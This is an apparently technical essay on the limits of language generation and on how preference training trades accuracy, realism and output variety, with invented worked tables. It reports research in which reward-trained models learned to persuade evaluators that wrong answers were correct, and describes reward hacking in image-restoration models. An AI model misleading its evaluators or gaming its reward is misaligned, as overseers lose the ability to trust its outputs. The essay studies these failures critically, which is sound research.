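A language model can also become more accurate by attempting less. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) give the extreme example of a model that outputs only "I am a language model" and so never hallucinates. They ask when a generator can avoid invalid output and still cover everything valid.

The starting point is a simplified setting that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A language is an infinite set of strings, and any string outside the set is a hallucination. The generator receives valid strings one at a time and must produce new ones. Its designer has a possibly infinite list of languages but does not know which is the true one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any such list, some generator eventually stops making errors. Their generator did so by producing an ever smaller part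 of the language.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives an example in which the strings are whole numbers. The language is either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all whole numbers from some starting point upwards. A generator that always outputs a number larger than any it has received never makes an error, but it leaves out the smaller numbers.

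Suppose the smallest number received so far is 5. Generating 4 is a hallucination if the language starts at 5, but omitting it leaves a gap if the language contains every whole number. An opponent who chooses the examples can present numbers from 5 upwards until the generator covers exactly that range, then present 4, and repeat this with each lower number. The examples will eventually include every whole number, but the generator will keep leaving some out.

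In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the same conflict affects every non-identifiable collection of languages, meaning one where no method can always work out the true language from valid examples. If a generator could produce all the valid strings and nothing else, a researcher could use it to identify the language, which the definition rules out. The proof covers generators that write one token at a time, as language models do.

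In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to all generators. They also show that letting the generator miss a finite number of valid strings is not enough to make the task possible, even for regular languages, which are far simpler than human ones. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) contains a related proof that a condition necessary for identification is also necessary for full coverage.

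The conflict is milder if the generator only has to cover a large share of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put the strings in a fixed order and measured the proportion that the generator produces. They found an algorithm that always covers a positive proportion and eventually stops making errors. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raises the guarantee to one half, which is the best possible because the opponent can use up the other half as examples.

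A generator can cover half of a language on average and still miss long stretches of it. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore examines coverage within each large stretch, and finds that validity and coverage conflict again under this stricter measure. According to *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), a generator that does as well as possible on one language may have to do worse on another.

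Deadlines have a similar effect. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, gave credit for a string only if it appeared by its deadline, which was earlier for more plausible strings. For some collections, any generator that eventually stopped hallucinating could cover only a vanishing share of the language on time. Allowing a hallucination rate that shrank towards zero restored the guarantee of one half, provided that the deadlines were not too tight. But Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, constructed a collection for which no amount of hallucination raises coverage above zero.

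Coverage is a weaker requirement than realism because it concerns which strings can appear, not how often they do. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) connects the two by showing that, for a class of "balanced" generators, a low hallucination rate and nearly full coverage together imply a small total-variation distance from the true distribution.

These theorems describe worst cases after unlimited examples, so they cannot be used to predict the error rate of a particular model. Ganju and colleagues remark that the most pessimistic prediction, a collapse to a tiny part of the language, is increasingly inconsistent with practice. The barrier also disappears if the generator receives examples labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for human feedback after pretraining. But raters who choose between two answers do not label the rejected one false, and both answers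 may be true or both false.

### A procedure for a chat model

A developer can adapt the two-score evaluation to a chat model and record preference separately:

1. Collect about 1,000 questions with reference answers that specialists have checked, and keep them out of training. Put the same questions to every checkpoint (a saved version of the model), with the same instructions and settings.

2. Measure accuracy by splitting each answer into separate factual claims and marking each one right or wrong against the reference. Count claims that the reference does not cover separately. Automatic graders can do this work only if the developer has tested their reliability.

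3. Measure realism by asking other experts, who have seen neither the references nor any model's answers, to answer the same questions. Show a judge one answer at a time, equally likely to come from an expert or from the checkpoint, and ask which it is.

4. Record the preference score, for example as the percentage of comparisons in which raters choose the checkpoint's answer over that of a fixed older model. Do not treat this number as a measure of realism.

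If a judge is right 70% of the time in the third step, the formula for the best possible observer implies that the total-variation distance is at least 0.4. An inattentive judge would make the model seem more realistic than it is, so it helps to use several judges, including a classifier that the developer trains on some of the answers and tests on the rest.

The experts answer the same questions as the model so that the judge can't tell the two sets of answers apart by topic. This departs from the independence that Flamich and colleagues require for translation and matches the case in their appendix. Different people should still write the references and the expert answers, because otherwise a checkpoint could raise both scores at once by imitating the references' wording.

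The developer must also decide whether the judge sees the question. A judge who doesn't see it can't tell when a fluent answer addresses a different question. Showing the question applies the stricter definition of realism that Cohen and colleagues used for images. It also exposes a conflict between the accuracy and realism scores, because experts make mistakes. If they get 5% of their claims wrong, a perfectly realistic model would too. The expert answers should therefore get the same accuracy check as the model's.

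### Four checkpoints compared

The figures in this table are invented. One checkpoint dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and realism and better on at least one.

| Checkpoint | Claims correct | Judge's success rate (50% is ideal) | Preference over older model | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: before preference training | 90% | 72% | 50% | none |
| B: light preference training | 88% | 62% | 58% | none |
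| C: heavy preference training | 81% | 70% | 71% | B and D |
| D: heavy preference training plus expert-written examples | 84% | 58% | 64% | none |

A, B and D are all reasonable choices. B is slightly less accurate than A, but its text is harder to distinguish from an expert's. D is less accurate than B and its text is even harder to distinguish. A developer of a medical reference tool might choose A, while someone who wanted a more natural writing assistant might prefer D.

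C is the least accurate of the four, and its answers are easier to recognise than those of B or D. The tradeoff between accuracy and realism cannot explain why C is worse than B, because B is better on both. The developer should look for another cause, starting with what the preference data rewarded.

A single combined score would have led to the opposite decision. Averaging accuracy and preference gives 70 for A, 73 for B, 76 for C and 74 for D, so C ranks first. From A to C, this score rises six points while the share of false claims nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. Different weights could put another checkpoint first, but a combined score would still not show which quality had changed.

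If each of the 1,000 questions yields one judgement, the standard error of a judge's success rate is about 1.5 percentage points. The two-point gap between A and C could therefore easily be due to chance, but the eight-point gap between B and C probably is not. Claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the developer should estimate the uncertainty in accuracy by resampling whole questions instead of individual claims.

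### How length and abstention distort the scores

A longer answer can have a higher percentage of correct claims and still contain more false ones. Suppose B makes four claims per answer and 88% of them are correct, which leaves an average of 0.48 false claims per answer. A wordier version adds four easy background claims, of which 96% are correct. Its accuracy rises to 92%, but it averages 0.64 false claims per answer. The developer should therefore report the number of false claims per answer alongside the percentage, and check separately whether the answer got the main point right.

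Length affects realism too. If experts write 100 words and the model writes 400, a judge can identify the source without reading either answer. One remedy is to give the experts and the model the same word limit. Another is to measure how often a judge can identify the source from the word count alone. If that judge is right 68% of the time and a judge who reads the answers is right 70%, length may account for most of the detectable difference.

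Abstention can change the accuracy figure even more. In an invented example where each answer contains one claim, a checkpoint learns to decline the 300 hardest of 1,000 questions. It had previously answered half of those 300 correctly.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 820 | 180 | 0 | 82% |
| After | 670 | 30 | 300 | 96% |

The percentage in the last column rises sharply because the model withheld 150 wrong answers and 150 right ones, although it learned no new facts. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Reporting the right, wrong and declined counts lets readers judge this. Comparing checkpoints only on questions they all answered removes some of the distortion, but those questions are probably easier.

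Refusals also make a model easier to recognise. If experts decline 5% of the questions and the model declines 30%, a judge who attributes every refusal to the model and every answer to an expert will be right 62.5% of the time. A realism score based only on the questions that both answered would show whether their answers are distinguishable as well.

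## Finding out what a preference reward pays for

Checkpoint C in the invented comparison was worse than B on both accuracy and realism, so the tradeoff between them could not explain C's results. The developer therefore needs to know which features of a response raise the preference reward. The training formula gives part of the answer, and the rest has to come from experiments on models and raters.

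### Three meanings of "perceptual quality"

Blau and Michaeli's theorem covers perceptual quality only when it is defined as a divergence between two distributions. "Perceptual quality" can also mean a score given to one output without a reference, such as NIQE for a photograph or log-perplexity for a passage of text. A third meaning is preference, measured by which of two outputs people choose.

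A model's outputs can score well individually even when their distribution is far from that of people's answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) study why chat models give such similar answers after preference training. In one example, a model is asked for a coffee joke five times and tells the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. A person could have written the joke, so it would do well on a single-output score, and a rater might enjoy it. But if people tell that joke one time in a hundred when asked for a coffee joke, the total-variation distance between the model and people is 0.99, and an observer who knows the model's habit can identify the source of a single joke 99.5% of the time.

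### The training formula

Preference training looks for the model that maximises

E[*r*(*y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *y* is an answer to a given request, *r*(*y*) is its reward, π₀ is the starting model and π is the model in training. E is the average over the answers π gives. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over those same answers. It penalizes drift from the starting model, and β is the weight of this penalty.

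The best possible model under this formula is

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which then becomes β log *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term is the same for every π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, has the same optimum.

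GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this kind of training matches a distribution, as realism requires, but the target distribution is the starting model's, reweighted by the reward. Human text affects that target only through what the starting model learned from it.

For any two answers *a* and *b*, the formula gives

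π\*(*a*)/π\*(*b*) = π₀(*a*)/π₀(*b*) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β)

A small difference in reward can therefore produce a huge difference in probability. The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that setting, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If two answers get the same reward, their relative probabilities don't change at any β, so a good answer that started out rare stays rare compared with an equally good common one.

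The penalty does limit the damage. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that no answer's probability falls to zero if the starting model gave every answer some chance. That guarantee matters little when the odds have changed by a factor of 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a few answers to the reward term itself, which the penalty only opposes.

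### A case with three answers

Suppose a starting model answers a medical question in one of three ways. It gives a correct but hedged answer with probability 0.5, a correct and plain one with probability 0.3, and a false but confident one with probability 0.2. The raters like confidence and cannot check the facts, so the three answers get rewards of 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

With β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their total, 2.79, gives final probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The share of correct answers falls from 80% to 47%.

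Suppose also that human experts would give these three kinds of answer in the same proportions as the model did before training. By this coarse measure, the model was then perfectly realistic, and an observer could do no better than chance at telling its answers from the experts'. The last column shows how often the best observer would be right after training.

| β | Correct, hedged | Correct, plain | False, confident | Best observer |
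|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 80% |

As the penalty weakens, the model gains reward but loses some accuracy and some realism, so it is not trading one of these for the other.

The effect on accuracy depends on the rewards. If the hedged answer received a reward of 1, the plain one 2 and the false one 0, the share of false answers would fall from 20% to 5% in the same calculation with β = 1. The best observer would still be right 64% of the time, because the model would now give plain answers more often than the experts do.

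In theory, a reward could make the model match human text. If *h*(*y*) is the probability that a person would give answer *y*, a reward of β log(*h*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) makes π\* equal to *h*. This reward is negative for any answer that π₀ gives more often than people do, however good the answer is. A rater comparing two answers cannot tell how often π₀ gives each one, so they could not supply this reward even if they tried.

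### Do trained models write more like people?

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after tuning. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts in six genres. They gave six language models the first passage and asked them to continue it in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the author's own second passage, using 66 features of vocabulary and grammar.

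Two of the models were base versions of Meta's Llama 3, and two were instruction-tuned versions, which Meta had trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. The base models used the features at rates close to human ones, while the tuned models wrote dense prose full of nouns. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also a tuned model, used present participial clauses (such as "leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as people did, and the word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

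Classifiers distinguishing human passages from a single model's output were typically right 93% to 98% of the time. A simpler classifier, which only adds up the features, did about as well on the tuned models but was right only about 75% of the time on the Llama base models. Even 75% implies a total-variation distance of at least 0.5, so the base models' output also differs greatly from human writing, and tuning appears to have increased the difference.

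This result fits the worked case but does not isolate the effect of preference training. Tuning includes several stages, and Reinhart and colleagues could not determine which one changed the style because companies do not publish the details. The models they studied are also from 2024.

Other studies have found similar results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 was the closest to human English overall. Sampling settings also mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo in its text-completion mode did very well when it sampled words freely but came second to last when it always chose the most probable word. A developer comparing checkpoints should therefore keep the sampling settings fixed.

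*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examines how models edit people's essays. Three models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, whereas people revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Asking for minimal edits did not prevent the shift.

Newer models still have recognisable styles. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) plots reviews by six models beside human ones, and each model's reviews form a separate cluster. The reviews by GPT 5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast are among the furthest from the human reviews. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces many features to two dimensions and can distort long distances, so the clusters are better evidence than the distances between them.

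*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Zamaraeva et al., 2026) reports a finding that resembles blur in images. Human writers differed more from one another than from any of the language models. The models wrote like an average author, close to every writer as a blurred edge is close to every possible sharp one. Only their grammar was less varied than that of the human texts; their vocabulary was more varied.

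### Where variety disappears during training

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time cannot match the variety of human writing, so loss of variety is one way to lose realism. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the training stage that causes this loss. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models with a public checkpoint after each training stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

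The Think models first learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct models also learned from a broader mixture of examples. Both then went through DPO and finally reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to checkable problems. The RL-Zero models were trained from the base model using only reinforcement learning, without the examples or preference pairs. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety.

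| Models | Change from examples | Change from preferences | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none used | none used | −7 | 93% |

Preference training removed a good deal of variety from the Instruct models and very little from the Think models, which had little left by then. In both cases, training on examples removed more. The RL-Zero result also shows that a reward does not necessarily eliminate variety in practice. The formula describes the end point of training, and a real run may stop well short of it.

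Other studies point to different causes. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that training on examples preserved variety and that DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on examples can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. These results are compatible if the data matter more than which method is used, as Karouzos and colleagues conclude.

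*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how predictable short stories from two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, were to an outside model as training progressed. Zephyr's stories became 24.9% less surprising per word or word piece after training on examples, and the figure after DPO was 24.0%. For OLMo-2 the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, DPO, the preference training step, did not make the stories any more predictable. Yet each family's own fully trained model gave the DPO stories a higher probability, relative to its base model, than it gave the earlier ones. DPO had moved the writing further towards the family's own style.

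Some loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers add variety too. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. On a test of following format instructions, 83.4% of the drop in variety remained, so most of the loss was among correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest came from eliminating programs that didn't work.

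Preference differed most clearly from realism in their creative-writing task. Story variety fell by 63% in both the Think and the Instruct models, but a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety, and their stories were preferred in only about half of the comparisons.

A trained model evidently still contains some of the missing answers but seldom gives them when the user wants only one. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers at once, each with its probability, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The method recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Most of the benefit may come from asking for several answers, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a plain list did about as well on questions with many valid answers.

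### What raters and reward models favour

The worked case assumed that raters reward confidence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested this by generating answers with different degrees of assertiveness and complexity. Raters preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgement of how many errors an answer contained. Their overall scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistency. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes a model more assertive.

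*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines the consequences of training on raters' preferences. Training with an ordinary, imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators that wrong answers were correct. The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, which rewarded an answer only if it was correct, or a program only if it passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure.

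These two experiments give direct evidence about the cause of lost accuracy. The same kind of training improved correctness when it rewarded correctness, but produced persuasive errors when it rewarded approval. The results also show why a developer who measures only approval might reject the more accurate model.

Length influences reward models less consistently. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists it with exclamation marks and bold text among the features that reward models can favour regardless of content. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one, and found opposite length biases in different models.

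| Reward model | Correct solution was concise | Correct solution was wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The reward model DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise. The other four models did worse when the correct solution was wordy, and correcting for length raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's score on wordy solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. A bias towards either long or short solutions can make a reward model choose a wrong answer, so it isn't safe to assume, as is common, that a particular model favours length.

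Developers can influence such biases through their instructions to raters. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human choices, were told to lean towards the shorter answer when they considered two answers tied. A reward model would learn to favour brevity if raters applied a rule like this often enough.

Familiarity may also influence raters' preferences. *Verbalized Sampling* analyzes 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked equally correct. The researchers measured each answer's typicality by the average log-probability a base model gave its tokens. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the pair than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

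Zhang and colleagues add this taste to the training formula. If the reward is the answer's true usefulness plus α log π₀(*y*), the optimum contains π₀(*y*) raised to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose two equally useful answers start with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities and dividing each by the sum of the squares gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the common answer becomes more common.

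The estimated weight α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates apply to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, whereas substituting 0.57 directly would give 6.7. An advantage of 0.4 in average log-probability would still multiply an answer's odds by nearly ten. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size in a real training run is uncertain.

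Developers often replace human raters with language models, which may not have the same preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed model judges pairs of stories and asked which was better. Training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. The upper limit of the estimated increase was about 5 percentage points, even for the pairs that differed most. The trained judges were more easily swayed by length and the order of the stories. This is evidence against one possible cause of sameness, but it comes from ten writing prompts and two families of small models.

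### Accuracy and calibration after training

Training after pretraining can greatly raise accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time. The Think model reached 92% after learning from examples and 93% after preference training and reinforcement learning. The final model was therefore no less accurate on these problems than it was before preference training, though these scores don't isolate that stage's effect.

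The base model could already solve most of these problems occasionally. Given 16 attempts per problem, every model in the study solved 94% to 97% of them at least once, so the main gain was in first-attempt accuracy. Mathematics is a favourable case because answers could be checked during the last stage of training. The result may not hold for medical or historical questions, where a rater may reward an answer without noticing its error.

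Preference training can also affect calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the example with an exponent of 2, suppose the common answer is correct 75% of the time. The starting model gives that answer 75% of the time, so its probabilities are well calibrated. The trained model gives it 90% of the time, but the answer is still correct only 75% of the time.

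Repeated answers from real models show a similar concentration. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports Liu's finding that, after preference training, repeated answers to between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions all meant the same thing. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions, so unanimous answers can easily be wrong. A developer who measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers would record complete certainty on every question where the answers matched.

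A model can express confidence in words, such as "definitely", whatever its internal probabilities are. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites 2024 work by Zhou and colleagues, which found that language models tend not to express uncertainty, and a 2025 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found poor numerical calibration. We would expect the first finding if raters mark down hedged answers. Developers should measure both verbal confidence and internal probabilities before and after preference training, because one can change without the other.

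### Putting a price on each feature

A developer can find out what a particular reward model pays for by changing one feature of an answer at a time. The simplest test uses several hundred questions with known answers and four versions of each answer, correct or false and hedged or confident. All four should have about the same length and format. These average rewards are invented:

| | Hedged | Confident |
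|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| False | −0.3 | 2.0 |

This reward model scores correct answers only 0.3 higher than false ones, but it scores confident wording 2.3 higher than hedged wording. With β = 1, switching from hedged to confident wording multiplies an answer's odds by about 10, while switching from false to correct multiplies them by 1.35.

The best answer in the table is both correct and confident, and training will probably produce it on questions the model can answer reliably. On other questions, the model can seldom give the correct answer, but it can always sound confident. It can then get the 2.3 but usually not the 0.3, so training makes its errors more confident.

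The same test works for other features, such as length, bold text or agreement with the user's opinion. It also needs a check that the reward model can tell good text from obviously bad text. Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with scrambled copies and asked their judges which was "more creative". One trained judge chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time, though it passed when asked which was "better". They also showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This precaution is worth taking with any judge that compares answers side by side.

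Reward values measured this way apply only to the kinds of answer tested, so the developer should repeat the test on answers from later checkpoints.

### Whether the theorem explains lost accuracy

A preference reward does not measure divergence from human text, so Blau and Michaeli's theorem does not prove that preference training must reduce accuracy. The studies of style also do not suggest that tuned models lost accuracy in exchange for writing more like people, since tuning appears to have made their writing less human-like.

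The evidence better supports the explanation that training optimises an imperfect proxy. The developer wants correct and useful answers but trains on raters' approval, which also rewards confidence, familiarity and sometimes length. The experiment with a perfect reward helps to distinguish the two explanations. If realism were the obstacle, a model close to the best achievable curve could become more accurate only by writing less realistically. A better reward should raise accuracy if the problem is the proxy, and it did in that experiment.

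One serious argument for the imaging comparison is that raters do reward human-like fluency. Zhang and colleagues examined two sets of human choices and found that base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 61% of pairs. Base models also have faults that no rater would like. One Llama 3 base model in the study by Reinhart and colleagues repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document. Raters' preference for fluent text would discourage such output and bring the model closer to human writing. If the model were already about as accurate as its level of realism allowed, the theorem could then apply, and the gain in realism might well reduce accuracy.

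This reply holds for a starting model that writes worse than people do. Once the model is fluent, a reward for familiarity keeps pushing it toward familiar phrasings. If people use one of two phrasings 75% of the time and the model already does the same, the exponent of 2 raises the model's share to 90%, further from human writing. Realism can therefore improve early in preference training and decline later, and a developer would have to test several checkpoints to see this. Image-restoration models trained on preferences make it easier to separate these effects, because researchers can compare each output with the true picture.

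## Image restoration trained on preferences: a test with known answers

In 2025, image-restoration researchers began training their models with preference methods borrowed from language models and text-to-image programs. They test on pairs of poor and good pictures of the same scene, so they can compare every output with the true image and measure directly how a preference reward affects accuracy.

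The studies use two kinds of measure. Reference-based measures compare the output with the true image. PSNR expresses squared error in decibels; a higher value means less error, and a drop of 3 decibels means the squared error has doubled. LPIPS compares a neural network's representations of the two images and is lower when they are more alike. No-reference measures, such as MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, score the output alone, and higher is better. They rate one image at a time, so a high score doesn't establish realism in Blau and Michaeli's sense.

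### Rewards that use only the output

Rewards differ in the same way. An output-only reward scores the restored picture by itself. An input-aware reward also uses the degraded picture, and a reference-based reward uses the true image, which is available in training but not when a customer restores an old photograph.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DSPO*, ran the clearest comparison of these rewards. They first trained diffusion models to enlarge photographs, using 84,991 pairs of degraded and clean images. They then generated four restorations of each degraded image with different settings, and used a segmentation program to divide these into regions, each covering one object. They chose the best and worst version of each region and applied direct preference optimisation to these pairs, giving larger regions more weight. They compared regions because the more attractive of two images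 can still contain the worse hallucination in one spot.

The automatic version of the method picks winners using eight measures, four reference-based and four no-reference. When Cai and colleagues used only the no-reference measures, PSNR on the standard RealSR test set fell from 25.15 to 22.55, about 80% more squared error, while MUSIQ rose from 69.1 to 70.2. With all eight measures, PSNR rose slightly, from 25.15 to 25.23, and MUSIQ rose from 69.1 to 69.4. Both runs used the same starting model and training method, so the labels probably caused the difference.

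Cai and colleagues also trained a version on human choices. Ten specialists ranked 2,500 regions from 500 images, and raters later preferred this version's pictures to the starting model's about three times out of four. Cai and colleagues claim that the method suppresses hallucination, but they support this mainly with example pictures and general quality measures. A count of false details would be stronger evidence.

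Training on an output-only reward can also worsen scores on other output-only measures. In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-IQA as the reward for three diffusion models (DiffBIR, SeeSR and DiT4SR) and tested each on four sets of photographs. In all twelve combinations, the CLIP-IQA score rose and every other measure they reported got worse. The pictures developed local defects and looked painted. CLIP-IQA gives one score for the whole picture, and a small defect hardly changes it, so the models could add defects with almost no loss of reward.

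### Stylised faces and repeated blemishes

In this kind of failure, called reward hacking, a model raises its score by exploiting a weakness in the reward. *DiffusionReward* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms of it in the restoration of damaged face photographs. In the more severe form, all the faces took on the same painterly style. In the other, the same unnatural blemishes, such as acne marks, appeared on many faces.

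Their reward model learned from 19,590 face photographs. They degraded each one, restored it with three existing programs, and compared the three results and the original in pairs, which gave 117,540 pairs. The original won every pair it was in. People judged 3,600 of the pairs, and a classifier trained on their choices labelled other pairs of restorations using six automatic measures. On 360 test pairs, the reward model agreed with people 87.8% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the general model it started from.

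This reward model scores a face using the restored picture and a short text description of the original, so it can penalise missing glasses but cannot check the exact shape of a nose. Wu and colleagues told annotators to favour natural skin texture over excessive smoothness, which may partly explain the blemishes, since acne marks are an easy way to add texture.

Wu and colleagues used three safeguards:

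- Reference-based penalties kept the restored face close to the original in LPIPS and in its coarse structure.
- A penalty on changes to the model's weights limited drift from the starting model.
- After every ten training steps, the reward model learned to prefer the original photographs to the restoration model's latest outputs.

The last safeguard makes the reward partly a measure of realism. The reward model now estimates how easily the outputs can be told apart from real pictures, as the second network did in Blau and Michaeli's digit experiment. In the ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, the acne marks disappeared when this safeguard was added.

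In the same tests, about three quarters of DiffBIR's improvement in accuracy didn't depend on the reward. Its average error in the position of facial landmarks fell from 2.27 to 1.96 with the first two safeguards and no reward, and to 1.86 with the full method. For a second model, OSEDiff, the error was slightly lower without the reward (2.34) than with the full method (2.41). The reward mainly added detail. Without it, DiffBIR's MUSIQ score fell from 74.5 to 54.7 and the faces looked too smooth. With the full method, the score was 74.8.

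### Teaching an output-only reward to find defects

Liu and colleagues kept a reward based only on the output, but used true images to train it. They cut regions out of restored pictures and pasted them into the true images, which gave them 30,000 mixed pictures with defects in known places. The reward model learned from these to map the defects and use that map to calculate its overall score. It also learned to rank the true image above the mixed picture, and the mixed picture above the full restoration.

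This reward was harder to train with, so Liu and colleagues began with plain CLIP-IQA and switched to stricter versions of their reward model in stages. On one test set, the stages made a large difference to DiT4SR's MUSIQ score, which was 71.8 before training, 72.0 after training without the stages and 73.5 with them.

Training DiT4SR with the defect-map reward improved its LPIPS on RealSR from 0.319 to 0.302, whereas using CLIP-IQA as the reward had worsened it to 0.332. People preferred the defect-map version to the original DiT4SR in 78.9% of comparisons for realism and 76.8% for fidelity. Liu and colleagues do not report PSNR because they consider it inadequate for measuring perceptual differences, so the effect on squared error is unknown.

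### Adding the degraded input

Song, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *RefReward-SR*, built a reward that takes the input into account. Their annotators saw a low-resolution picture beside four high-resolution candidates and ranked the candidates by whether they agreed with the low-resolution picture and whether the objects in them looked plausible. Song and colleagues used the 4,699 groups that passed quality checks to train Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model that handles images and text, to score a candidate given the low-resolution picture.

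On 200 test groups, the trained model agreed with people on 85.0% of pairs, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (84.7%). LPIPS agreed on 62.5% and PSNR on 41.8%. General-purpose models without this training, such as Gemini 3 Pro (58.8%), did poorly, partly because they often gave similar pictures identical scores, which usually counted as disagreement.

The human rankings also show that preference and accuracy can conflict. Annotators ranked the output of one restoration program, LucidFlux, above the real photograph in 14.2% of comparisons, and the output of another, HYPIR, in 12.8%. A reward that matched the annotators perfectly would therefore sometimes give a higher score to an invented detail than to the true one.

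Song and colleagues trained C-FLUX, a diffusion model for enlarging photographs, with their reward and two other terms. LPIPS compares the output with the true image, while DeQA scores the quality of the output alone. PSNR on RealSR rose from 24.42 to 24.68, LPIPS improved from 0.338 to 0.320, and MUSIQ rose from 68.7 to 71.7.

In the ablation tests, the degraded input alone did not keep the restorations accurate. Without the LPIPS term, C-FLUX's LPIPS worsened to 0.403, well above its starting value, although MUSIQ and the other no-reference scores were higher than with the full reward. This is the null-space problem again, since images with different fine details can shrink to the same low-resolution picture. Removing the input-aware term changed the reference-based measures only slightly, but some objects came out distorted.

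Fifteen volunteers compared the outputs of five programs on 20 photographs. The trained model won 72.7% of its comparisons and C-FLUX won 60.2%. The difference favours the new reward, but the test was small.

### Grading hallucination directly

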